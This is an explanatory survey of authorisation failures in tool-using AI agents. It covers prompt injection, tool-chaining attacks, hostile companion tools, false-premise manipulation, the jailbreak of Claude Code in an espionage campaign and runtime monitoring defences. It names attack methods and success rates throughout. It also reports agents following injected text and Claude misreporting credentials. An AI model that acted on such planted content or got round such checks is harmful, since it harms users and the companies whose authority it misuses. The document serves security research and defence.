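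Pairs of users and targets are also coarse. A buyer may access their own order, so the condition does not cover a £400 refund on a £40 purchase. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) uses a somewhat finer unit, an object paired with a right such as reading or writing. It defines a confused deputy as one that exercises a privilege because of a request from a user who lacks that privilege.

The words "as a consequence" exclude coincidences. An agent that reads the salary table for a scheduled payroll report while the employee is chatting with it is not a confused deputy. Causation was easy to establish for the compiler, which opened the billing file because the customer had named it. With an agent, somebody has to work out which of the many texts in the model's context led to the call. Siu and colleagues assume an ideal function that does this, and acknowledge that real systems can only approximate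 it.

### When the user has every right

In Sotiropoulos's EchoLeak example, a hidden instruction leads the agent to send a user's earlier emails to an outsider. The user is authorised to read and send those emails, so (user, target) is in *R* and the narrow condition does not apply.

Many security researchers call this a confused deputy too. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to any agent that uses its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal because injected content manipulated it. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses this wider sense.

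Siu and colleagues distinguish the two and class the email case as indirect prompt injection. Their definition of injection requires both an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that doesn't serve the user's task. If a user asks for help with a recipe, an oven temperature given on the recipe's website meets only the first requirement, so the agent can safely follow it.

The narrow and wide senses differ mainly in who counts as making the request. If the outsider who wrote the hidden instruction counts, the case fits Hardy's pattern, because the outsider cannot open the mailbox but got the agent, which can, to do so. The definition matters in practice because a check on the user's permissions stops only some of these cases.

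| Case | Whose words led to the action? | Could the person using the software do it directly? | Would checking that person's permission stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compiler overwrites the billing file | The customer's | No | Yes |
| The agent shows everyone's salaries | The employee's | No | Yes |
| The agent refunds a neighbour's order | The buyer's | No | Yes |
| The agent sends a user's emails to an outsider | The outsider's | Yes | No |

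Running the agent in the user's own session would therefore fix the salary case but leave the mailbox exposed. David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent reading an outsider's message could not send the user's emails anywhere. The support agent, when reading a buyer's email, could still refund that buyer's order if the marketplace's policy entitled the buyer to a refund, but it could not change a seller's bank details.

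### Why exposing a tool does not authorise a call

Companies often try to control an agent by choosing its tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that this leaves the more important decision unmade. Capability gating determines whether the support agent can call `update_payout_account` at all. Per-call authorisation determines whether it may change this seller's account to this bank account number for the person who asked. (A "capability" in this phrase is simply a tool that the agent can call, whereas each of Hardy's capabilities gave access to a particular object.)

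The harness may also check the form of a call. Each tool has a schema that lists its arguments and their types, so the harness can reject a call with a missing account number or with a word where the digits should be. But a stranger's bank account number has the same form as a seller's, and it might even belong to a real account in good standing. The only thing wrong with it is that the seller never chose it, and the schema contains no information about that. If the harness runs every well-formed call, the model, having read the stranger's email, effectively decides who gets paid.

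The harness or the payment service can refuse the call only if it has a list of the accounts each seller has verified, which the model cannot change. Text in an email can then change the account number the model proposes, but not the list the software checks it against. The broader principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every use of authority, not just when a program starts. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper is a standard source for it.

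Capability gating is still worthwhile, since removing the payout tool prevents every bad call to it. The marketplace cannot remove `issue_refund`, because the agent needs it to make correct refunds, even though the agent can also use it to make wrong ones.

### An audit of three frameworks

Developers often build agents with frameworks that already contain the code for running tool calls. In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company's services. Mellafe Zuvic used fixed versions so that others could examine the same code, and looked for a default check that compares a call's actual argument values with a policy before the call runs and blocks the call if the comparison fails.

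All three frameworks had capability gating by default, but none had such a check. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model named, usually validate the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can add a human approval step, but it isn't on by default. LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists and passes it the model's values. A person can approve the call only if the tool's author has written that step. The Stripe toolkit restricts the agent to a list of actions and to the scope of its API key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and redirect address the model chose.

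Mellafe Zuvic also demonstrated the gap with a prepared tool call to replace a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's normal code ran the call against a simulated merchant system and changed the account. A companion test on LlamaIndex exposed the same gap. ScopeGate, a checker Mellafe Zuvic built, refused the same call. Because the call was prepared in advance, the test shows how the framework handles a bad call but not how often a model would produce one.

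The audit covers default settings in particular versions of three frameworks and does not claim a vulnerability in any product. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and could not examine Stripe's remote server, which may make further checks. A developer who adds a check, or who connects only tools without side effects, avoids the problem. Mellafe Zuvic has an interest in the finding because it supports the case for ScopeGate, although anyone can check the code.

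Framework makers cannot know which bank accounts belong to which sellers, so it is reasonable for them to leave developers to supply that information. But a framework could refuse to run a payment tool until the developer has supplied a policy for it, and none of the three does this by default.

### How often models attempt unauthorised calls

The gap in the frameworks matters more because attacks often get models to produce unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a companion test of 27 models, in which the attacks presented the forbidden action as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%.

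These figures count attempts made in a sandbox with simulated systems, so no money or secrets left it. In a real deployment, a later check might have stopped some of the calls. The comparison between cheap and flagship models has no paired confidence interval, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Both groups contained models with high rates, but the individual scores Mellafe Zuvic reports differ widely. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action in every trial, while GLM-5.2 did in 8.7% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did.

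Mellafe Zuvic calls the cheaper group "deployment-tier", inferring from their cost that these models suit agents that handle large volumes of traffic. The test did not establish which models companies use. Still, a marketplace that answers thousands of emails a day has an obvious reason to choose a cheaper model, and a company that does so should not rely on results from a flagship model.

The averages are hard to compare with the 19.6% in *INFUSE* because the two tests used different models, attacks and measures of success. Neither test shows the share of real emails that would lead to an unauthorised payment, which also depends on how many emails contain an attack.

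### How a read-only limit gets lost between agents

The authority behind a call becomes harder to trace when several agents share a task. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of some invoices. An orchestrator agent plans the work and delegates parts of it to other agents, including a finance sub-agent.

1. The user authorises the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, a task that requires only reading.
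2. The orchestrator opens a message that contains an outsider's text.
3. The text asks for something with a side effect, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this request to the finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. This is where the limit is lost.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service confirms the caller's identity, but it cannot tell that the user asked only for a summary or that an email prompted the payment.

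The limit was fragile even before step 4, because it depended entirely on how the agent interpreted the user's request. Surapani and colleagues note that people usually give agents a goal, such as "summarize and send the report", and leave the model to infer the operations. Passing the sub-agent a read-only token could have let the payment service enforce the limit, but only if the sub-agent had to use that token instead of a more powerful credential of its own.

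Whether the invoice payment meets the narrow condition depends on the user's own permissions. It does if the user is a clerk who isn't allowed to make payments, but not if the user is a finance director who can pay any invoice. The outsider has misused the agents' authority in both cases. Checking the user's permission at step 5 would therefore block the payment if the email was in the clerk's inbox, but not if it was in the director's.

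Hardy's pattern can also occur between the two agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a confused deputy failure in which an agent without permission for an action asks an agent with permission to perform it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. The paper attributes this partly to training, because models generally do not learn to question the authority of whoever prompts them. In the invoice case, the finance sub-agent might also lack the information to do so if it received only the orchestrator's message and not the user's request. The paper also describes a variant in which an agent creates a new agent and delegates the forbidden action to it.

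The invoice path is an illustration, and Surapani and colleagues do not report how often it occurs. There is more evidence about a related weakness in servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server usually holds the credentials for a service and makes calls on agents' behalf, so the service can identify the server but not the agent or person behind the request. If the server also fails to check who is calling, it can use permission granted by one person to carry out someone else's request.

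In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for this fault in 6,137 MCP servers. Their tool traced the paths in each server's code from incoming calls to sensitive operations. If the code did not show whether every call was checked for authorisation, the tool ran the server and made test calls. It classified 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure because they lacked authorisation, or cached or reused it without tying it to the caller. When the researchers tested how well the tool detected authorisation, it found 90–92% of the true cases, with false positive rates of 4–5%.

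The exact share is also uncertain because a breakdown by category in the same paper adds up to 3,160 insecure entries out of 5,714, or 55%, so "about half" is a safer summary than 46.4%. Insecure servers also vary in how dangerous they are. A server open to a network may accept calls from strangers, while one that only one person's agent can reach has no other callers to mix up. Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found 8 with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

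## Harm built from calls that are each permitted

An agent can cause harm even if a company checks every call against the permissions of the person behind it. Suppose the marketplace's support agent may look up customers' addresses, because people ask about deliveries, and may email anyone, because buyers and sellers write from all sorts of accounts. Together, these permissions let the agent email a list of customers' addresses to a stranger. In *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang and colleagues call such a combination an "unsafe action chain" and list it among the risks that appear once an agent can act through tools.

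### Why safety does not compose

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that safe parts can form an unsafe system when two abilities can jointly produce a third.

Let *A* be the set of things an agent can do at the start. Each rule lists abilities that together give rise to others. Starting with *A*, we add the results of every rule whose conditions are all present, and repeat until nothing new appears. The resulting set is the closure of *A*, written cl(*A*), and contains everything the agent can eventually reach. The agent is safe if cl(*A*) does not contain a forbidden result *f*.

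In the marketplace's case, let *u*₁ be reading customers' addresses, *u*₂ emailing strangers, and *f* giving strangers those addresses. The only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. Then

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁} and cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

An agent is safe with either ability alone but unsafe with both. Two agents that each have one ability are also unsafe when they work together, so a company that tests them separately can't be sure the pair is safe. A diagram in which each arrow means "this ability is enough to obtain that one" would not show the problem either, because neither ability is enough on its own.

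Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that the idea is old. Security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades. The proof shows that separate checks cannot guarantee safety, but it does not show that combinations often do harm. Spera also examined 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks and found joint dependencies in 42.6% of them. Most of these are presumably innocent, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

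The closure is fast to compute once somebody has written the rules, but writing them is harder because the marketplace's operators would have to anticipate every harmful combination of its tools. Spera's model also assumes that an agent never loses an ability it has gained. This makes the order of steps irrelevant in the model, although order matters a great deal when the steps change or delete things.

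### A document destroyed in three steps

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to compress the only copy of a patent application to save space, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to clear out old ZIP archives.

| Call | What a check on this call alone has to go on | Copies left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the document into a ZIP archive | The call creates a file and removes nothing | 2 |
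| Delete the original | The user has named one file to remove | 1 |
| Delete all ZIP archives | The user wants to remove files that people often treat as temporary | 0 |

Suppose an agent compresses a document, deletes the original, and then clears the archives. If the user may delete files, all three calls pass a permission check. The third call destroys the only remaining copy, but on most days the same call with the same arguments would remove only clutter. If the agent had cleared the archives first, the new archive would have survived. No list of permitted calls can distinguish the two orders, because both contain the same calls.

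A stricter rule for single calls doesn't solve this. Blocking every deletion would stop all ordinary tidying, as well as the second call, which was made while the content was still safe in the archive. The harness should instead check whether a deletion would remove the last copy, which requires tracking what the archive contains and what has happened to the original.

Li, He and colleagues present the sequence as an attack, but a forgetful user could make the same three requests in good faith over a month.

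### How often agents finish the chain

STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining) used language models to build its test cases automatically. One model planned a chain of two to six calls in which only the last would do harm. Another ran each call in a simulated environment and repaired any that failed. A third wrote ordinary-sounding requests to go with the early steps. This produced 483 cases across 66 environments, including banking, travel and office work.

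Each agent under test received a conversation history in which the early steps had already happened, so it did not carry them out itself. A model playing the user then had up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call. GPT-4.1 judged the outcome.

Across eight models, the average attack success rate was 80.0% after one turn and 91.2% after three. Seven models ended above 90%, while Magistral-Small reached 77.8%. Magistral-Small refused in at most 3.1% of cases, so the researchers attribute its lower score partly to a lack of skill. GPT-4.1 refused in 1.9% of cases on the first turn and almost never after that.

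Because the history was prepared, these figures measure how readily agents take the last step, not how often they would complete a whole chain. The chain also accounts for only part of the success. On 390 of the cases, a single request with the same harmful goal but no build-up succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for STAC. Some of that gap may come from STAC allowing several attempts.

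Later models did little better in a test where the attacker adapted its requests to the agent's responses. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that tool chaining succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 94.6% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 95.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73.3%. Attempts to persuade Claude to carry out the whole harmful task succeeded in only 27.2% of cases. This fits the composition argument, since Claude's safety training seems to work much better on a recognisably harmful task than on its separate pieces. Newer models have since replaced all three.

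The attacker in these tests is the agent's own user. Jiang and colleagues point out that this limits the threat, because a user can misuse only their own agent. The threat is most serious when the agent has access that its user lacks, as the marketplace's support agent does.

### The defence prompt

Li, He and colleagues also tested four prompts on GPT-4.1 with added instructions that might help an agent notice a chain. The best one told the agent to consider the whole conversation before each tool call, list who might be affected, weigh the harms against the benefits, and refuse if the harms were greater.

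| Defence | Attack success after one turn | After two turns | After three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Mark the user's text with a special character | 85.3% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| Warn about ten common failures | 85.1% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
| Summarise the user's intent | 79.3% | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% |

The researchers report that their prompt cut attack success by up to 28.8%, meaning 28.8 percentage points after one turn. By the third turn the difference was 6.7 points, and the prompt did no better than asking for a summary of the user's intent. An attacker who tries again therefore recovers most of the lost success. All 483 cases were attacks, so the results don't show how often the prompt would make an agent refuse legitimate work.

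Jiang and colleagues found similar limits with two other simple defences. A safety reminder in the system prompt lowered the success rate of tool-chaining attacks to between 57.9% and 75.7% on the three models above. Llama Guard, a separate model that screens prompts, lowered it more, to between 46.7% and 49.0%.

### When one tool collects or corrupts another's data

The tools themselves can also combine to cause harm. Developers often give an agent a pool of tools from a public collection, and the agent chooses among them by reading descriptions that the tools' makers wrote. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS 2026 security conference) studies what happens when one tool in the pool is hostile.

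The hostile tool's description presents it as a helper for a popular tool, for example one that prepares the popular tool's input or checks its output. An agent that needs the popular tool then tends to call the helper just before or after it. The harness permits the call because the developer installed the helper, and the call looks relevant to the task.

In cross-tool harvesting, the hostile tool collects data from another tool. The frameworks do not let tools read each other's results directly, but the model has those results in its context. If the hostile tool lists that data among its arguments, the model fills it in. A user's location or the contents of a document can then reach the hostile tool's maker without anyone breaking into the tool that supplied them.

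In cross-tool polluting, one tool corrupts another's data, either by running first and changing its input or by running afterward and changing its result. In one demonstration, a tool presented as a financial data validator raised a reported share price by 10%. In another run, an agent that needed Netflix's share price received the ticker symbol for Nike.

To measure the exposure, the researchers built a scanner called Chord, which creates a hostile tool to pair with a given tool and tests the two with a working agent. They collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex and tested the 66 that they could set up without paying or building a complex environment. Agents called the hostile tool alongside 50 of these 66 tools. The hostile tools harvested data in 48 cases and polluted data in 45.

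Those 66 tools are potential victims, and the study does not estimate how many hostile tools are in circulation. A tool counted as affected if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds, so the counts overstate how reliable the attacks are. In a separate trial on ten of the susceptible tools, a companion that ran first harvested data in 49.4% of attempts and polluted it in 17.7%.

More capable models were easier to exploit. In 75.2% of attempts, GPT-4o called a companion tool designed to run first. The smaller Llama 4 Scout did so in only 25.9%, often failing to recognize that one tool was supposed to depend on the other.

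Existing defences had little effect. With each of four defences in place, the companion tool that ran first still harvested data in 50% to 59% of attempts, at least as often as without them. Three of the four look for planted instructions or for tools unrelated to the task, but the hostile tools appear to belong in the task. IsolateGPT, which confines each tool to its own compartment, also failed to keep the hostile tool out. In all ten runs of one test, its planner scheduled that tool directly after the tool it targeted.

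A malicious tool can influence an agent that never calls it. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the tool's poisoned description stays in context while the model plans, and can affect its choice of other tools at every step. They also found that defences against prompt injection transfer poorly to this attack. A log of the agent's calls would not include the malicious tool, which limits what any check based only on past calls can explain.

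### What a check on the whole sequence needs

*AgentTrust* (2026) reports that most production guardrails check one call at a time. Catching the failures above requires a record of what has happened so far and rules that refer to it.

That record includes state, meaning what exists now and what earlier calls have changed. A rule against deleting the last copy of a document would have saved the patent application, provided the harness kept track of copies.

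The record also has to include provenance, or where each value came from. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe two runs of a banking agent that make the same three calls: read the inbox, fetch past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. The researchers express the rule in a logic that can refer to the past:

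transfer(*p*) → ◆ known_payee(*p*),

where ◆ means "at some earlier point". In words, the agent may pay *p* only if *p* has already appeared as a known payee. Another way to track provenance is to attach labels that travel with the data.

Finally, some harm comes only from the combined effect of many calls. If the marketplace limits each refund to £50, the agent can still send the same buyer twenty refunds of £40. Preventing this requires a rule about cumulative effects, such as a maximum refund per buyer per month, so the guardrail must keep a running total and track time. Similarly, one of Kekatos and colleagues' rules allows an agent to operate a device no more than twice in six hours.

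They propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data, any approval, and the state before and after. None of the three attack benchmarks they examined recorded real times or structured state. Researchers therefore cannot use those recordings to test a rule about last copies or monthly totals.

### False alarms

Kekatos and colleagues tested a simpler set of five rules on existing recordings instead of live agents. The rules required earlier approval for deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing settings. The rules flagged the final harmful call in 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%). On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents with tools, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

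That false alarm rate is too high for automatic blocking. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, the rules would flag about 70 attacks and 2,900 harmless runs out of every 10,000. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules to select runs for human review, but reviewers would mostly be reading harmless runs. Banking was the worst case. The rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks there, but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because both involve sending money.

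This is partly due to the recordings. AgentDojo's user gives one instruction at the start and sends nothing more, so the agent cannot propose an action and receive approval. With no approvals to find, the rules flagged every risky kind of call, as a list of keywords would have done. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks where users can reply, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of recordings.

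Using provenance reduced false alarms but also caught fewer attacks. When the researchers replaced the general rule about money with the rule about known payees, false alarms fell from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, and the share of successful attacks detected fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. In a set of 700 harmless runs from many models, the change removed 75 false alarms.

The payee rule is only as reliable as the record it checks. One planted line that resembled a genuine account entry stopped the rule from flagging 94.0% of the banking runs it had previously flagged, and a similar rule for email recipients failed in 99.0%. The researchers then changed the rules to accept a value only if it came back in response to a lookup the agent had made. This stopped the tested attack completely without adding false alarms or missing more attacks. Without an attacker, the original and revised rules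 gave identical results, so ordinary testing would not have shown which to use.

### Delay, and keeping a shorter record

The first alarm came at the harmful call itself in 61.5% of STAC chains and earlier in only 11.8%. A check that runs in the background would often report the damage after it was done. To prevent the damage, the harness has to hold each risky call until the check finishes, which adds delay.

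Most of that delay comes from consulting a language model. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against written specifications, added an average of 4.38 seconds per recorded run, and a single model call accounted for 92.5% of this. A four-second delay matters little in a coding task that lasts several minutes.

If a model rereads the whole history before every call, the amount it reads per call grows with the session. Over 20 equal steps, it would read the equivalent of 210 steps. *AgentTrust* reduces this rereading by storing earlier assessments and examining only what has changed. It recognises multi-step attacks by comparing the session with seven predefined chains, such as data theft and data destruction, so its designers must have anticipated the pattern.

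*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a short running record instead. Before each call, a small model updates the record with the user's purpose and anything suspicious, then uses it to decide whether to allow the call. In one example, the agent finds a confidential strategy document, looks up an outside contact and prepares to email the document to that person. The model allows the first two calls and blocks the third, because the record already shows that the document is confidential and the recipient works elsewhere.

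After training, this system reduced the success of STAC attacks on a GPT-5.1 agent from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. It processed about 7,000 extra tokens per task. A trained judge that reread the full history processed 12,900 extra tokens, let through 16.7% of attacks, and allowed the agent to complete 77.8% of harmless tasks. Before training, the version with notes blocked every attack but also every harmless task, so a low attack success rate alone is little evidence that such a system works well.

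The test used only a few dozen attacks and 18 harmless tasks, and the training data came from the same source. When Wang and colleagues let a stronger attacker read the notes and the judge's reasons, the attack success rate rose to 25.0%. They attribute the remaining weakness to claims about things outside the session, which cannot be checked against the notes.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that checks on state can increase the number of tasks an agent completes. The checks were short pieces of code that examined a call's arguments and the current database. They stopped mistaken changes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed and made the task impossible to finish.

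## Steering an agent's reasoning so that a forbidden call looks justified

In induced reasoning, the attacker supplies a premise and leaves the agent to draw the conclusion. For example, a buyer who wants too large a refund can misstate the refund policy in an email to a marketplace's support agent, and the agent will then work out the larger amount itself. It uses the right tool on the right order for the right customer, and the email contains no instruction for a filter to find.

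Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, compare injected commands with altered premises in a benchmark they built at Amazon. In one case, the agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells it that the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, determines the refund. The buyer's evidence supports a refund of $1,074.99. An injected command would ask for the higher amount. An altered premise might be a false rule that refunds include repair costs, or a false report of the authorised total.

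A premise need not look like an instruction, so the researchers count planted content as an injection, whatever its wording, if it is meant to influence a decision its source has no authority over. The buyer has no authority over the refund amount, so a false statement about it counts. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a lie about the damage would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer. This definition is broader than Siu and colleagues', which covers only instructions.

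### Claimed authority

A planted text may claim to come from the user, the company or an administrator. The agent has no way to authenticate the sender.

In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested different wordings of the same planted instructions on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its reasoning mode off, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B complied in 60% of runs when the text was presented as a message from the user, and in 36% when the text openly told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the pretense of coming from the user may not explain the whole gap.

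An agent may also treat a text as authoritative because of where it appears. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) ran 328 cases on each of 20 combinations of harness and model, with models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their six attack strategies included impersonating an authority and falsely presenting the attacker's request as a priority. Agents did or attempted something unsafe in 68.0% of the 6,560 runs and still completed the user's task in 97.4% of those unsafe runs.

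Covertly embedded text succeeded in 98.7% of runs when it was part of a skill, a bundle of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, but in 46.5% when it came from a tool service. These figures exclude runs where the agent may never have seen the text. Skills probably had the higher rate because an agent loads a skill in order to follow it. The two groups contain different cases, but even among cases with the same task, strategy and intended harm, success rates differed between locations by an average of 40.6 percentage points.

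### Claimed purpose

A user can also lie about why they want something. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, and the company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

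The operators directly bypassed the training that should have led Claude to refuse. They told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and kept the wider plan out of the agents' context.

The agent could not check whether the operators worked for a security firm or whether the targets had agreed to a test. A tester hired to probe a client's network may make the same calls as a spy, but the tester has the client's permission, which a user's assurance cannot establish. Verifying the user's employer would not be enough either, since a real tester could attack an organisation that never hired them.

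Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an intrusion. Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The individual tasks looked routine, but the activity went on long enough to trigger detection.

The company says role-play was the key to getting Claude to take part, but it does not separate the effect of the false identity from the effect of dividing up the work. It also does not report how many requests Claude refused.

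### False facts and criteria

An attacker can misstate the facts or how the agent should judge them, as with the contradictory criteria in Narajala and Narayan's example of "reasoning path hijacking." In either case, nothing checks the attacker's claim against the record or rule that governs the decision.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well such claims work in 90 cases about office work, software projects and marketplace disputes. Within each case, they varied only what the text tried to make the agent believe, and kept the task, the attacker, the location of the text and the harmful outcome the same. They tested 1,343 attacks on five models, first without a defence and then with a filter that uses a language model to remove suspected injections.

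| Target of the planted text | Form in the refund case | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | A request for the higher refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Decision rule | A false rule that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | A false warning about paying less | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available options | A false minimum refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Meaning of a reading | A false explanation of the displayed total | 12.4% | 9.5% |
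| Current state | A false authorised total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Without a defence, false premises about rules, options and states succeeded more often than commands to produce the harmful outcome, while those about consequences and readings succeeded less often. The filter changed this ranking and stopped most commands, but attacks that misreported the current state still succeeded about five times as often as commands. A sentence about an order's authorised total resembles the data the agent needs, so a filter is less likely to remove it.

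In a closer study of two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly resisted the planted content in 44.3% of runs and GLM-5 in 25.1%. When Sonnet resisted a command, it also identified the text as manipulation 69.2% of the time. Both models identified manipulation least often when the planted content was a false state or reading. An agent may therefore use the correct figure without warning anyone that it was given a false one.

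These tests probably favour the agent, because in every case the user named the source or procedure that should settle the question, and the agent could consult it. A customer's email to a support agent doesn't include such guidance, although the marketplace could put it in the system prompt.

### Apparent necessity

An attacker can plant text that presents a forbidden call as a step the task requires. The agent usually has no independent list of required steps to check this claim against. It works out the steps from the user's request and from what it reads, so the attacker's text becomes part of the evidence.

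Mellafe Zuvic compared crude injections with task-aligned ones. Both were commands to take the same dangerous action, but the task-aligned version added the false premise that the action was necessary to finish the user's work.

| Model | Attempts after a crude injection | Attempts after a task-aligned injection |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |
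| Latam-GPT, in English | 32.0% | 52.0% |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24.0% | 4.0% |

The first three models had 46 to 74 paired trials each, and increases this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The attacks all came from one author's collection and were delivered in one way, in a single turn. Mellafe Zuvic also selected these results from a larger benchmark, so other models may show smaller effects.

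With Latam-GPT, a Latin American adaptation of Meta's Llama 3.1, the result was the opposite in Spanish. The task-aligned version reduced the model's attempts from 24.0% to 4.0%, a statistically clearer change than the rise in English. The model may be more robust in Spanish, or it may have looked safe only because it formatted calls badly, since the test used a compressed model that had to write its tool calls as ordinary text. In a separate Spanish payment scenario, the same model attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials, so it is unlikely to resist Spanish-language attacks in general.

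The increases for the first three models are much larger than any difference in the Amazon benchmark, where the most successful kind of premise worked only 6.2 percentage points more often than commands. In that benchmark, even the commands concerned a decision the task already required. This suggests that a text's relevance to the task matters more than whether it is a command or a claim, although the two studies also used different models and attacks.

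A web page can make a forbidden call look necessary to an agent through text the user doesn't see. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose harness automatically fetches any page a user mentions and adds its title, description and text to the model's context. In the tests, the user asked for a summary of a page containing planted text that presented an outgoing network request as a routine requirement. The agent often sent the request, with a secret from its context attached, and then gave the user a harmless-looking answer.

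The attack succeeded in about 89% of 480 runs, and 95% of the successful attacks passed checks on the agent's final answer. Splitting the secret across several requests reduced the amount leaked in any single request by 73%, which also made the theft harder to spot in network traffic.

Lan and colleagues compare this with server-side request forgery, an older attack in which an outsider gets a server to send a request on their behalf by controlling part of that request. With an agent, the outsider instead controls text that the model reasons over. The model builds the request, so the outsider doesn't need to know the format of the agent's tools.

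The experiment used one small model with a minimal system prompt, and the secret was plainly visible in the model's context. The planted text also specified what to send and where. The result therefore shows that a web page can shape a network request through the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show that an agent would leak the same secret if the page contained only false facts.

### Why refusal training does little here

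Refusal training works best when the harm is visible in the request. A request for working ransomware is suspicious whoever makes it. But a refund of $1,074.99 is wrong only if the order record authorises less, and a network scan is wrong only if the network's owner has not agreed to it. A model trained to refuse all refunds and scans would also refuse honest customers and hired security testers.

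This helps explain why explicit refusals were so rare in *INFUSE* and why tasks that looked legitimate in isolation got past Claude's safety training in the espionage campaign. The agent needs a fact about the world that further training on which requests are harmful cannot supply.

Training can still help when the agent can check the fact. In the Amazon benchmark, agents that resisted planted content cited the source the user had designated in about 99% of cases. A developer could train a model to look for that source and prefer it over a buyer's claim. But Claude had no such source in the espionage campaign, and the marketplace's agent could not look up whether goods arrived broken.

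### Does the reasoning cause the action?

Correcting an agent's reasoning might prevent a bad call if the agent reasoned from a false premise, but correcting its written reasoning is unlikely to help if it chose the call first and wrote the justification afterwards.

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, give some support to the second view. They ran 576 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks against each of nine small open-weight models. Between 81.9% and 100% of the attacks took control of the agent. In 88.8–100% of the successful attacks, the agent called the malicious tool in its next action after reading the planted text.

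The researchers then searched the agents' written reasoning for words that indicated how they responded to the attack. In successful attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, 66.1% of the reasoning showed no hesitation. Another 10.9% rationalised the malicious action, for example by treating it as part of the user's task, and 6.2% contained words of resistance such as "suspicious", but the agent still complied.

The models' internal probabilities suggested less certainty than their words. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a model assigns a probability *p*ᵢ to every possible next token. The entropy of that distribution is

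*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. It was higher in hijacked runs than in harmless ones, and Zhu and colleagues interpret this as hidden hesitation.

The evidence does not fully support that interpretation. Hijacked and harmless runs began with similar probabilities and diverged only later, and the hijacked runs took more turns, so the uncertainty may come from a longer and more confused conversation. Searching for words like "maybe" is also a crude test of hesitation. Some of the reasoning looked like rationalisation, but the agents wrote it before making the call, so the study cannot show whether it influenced them.

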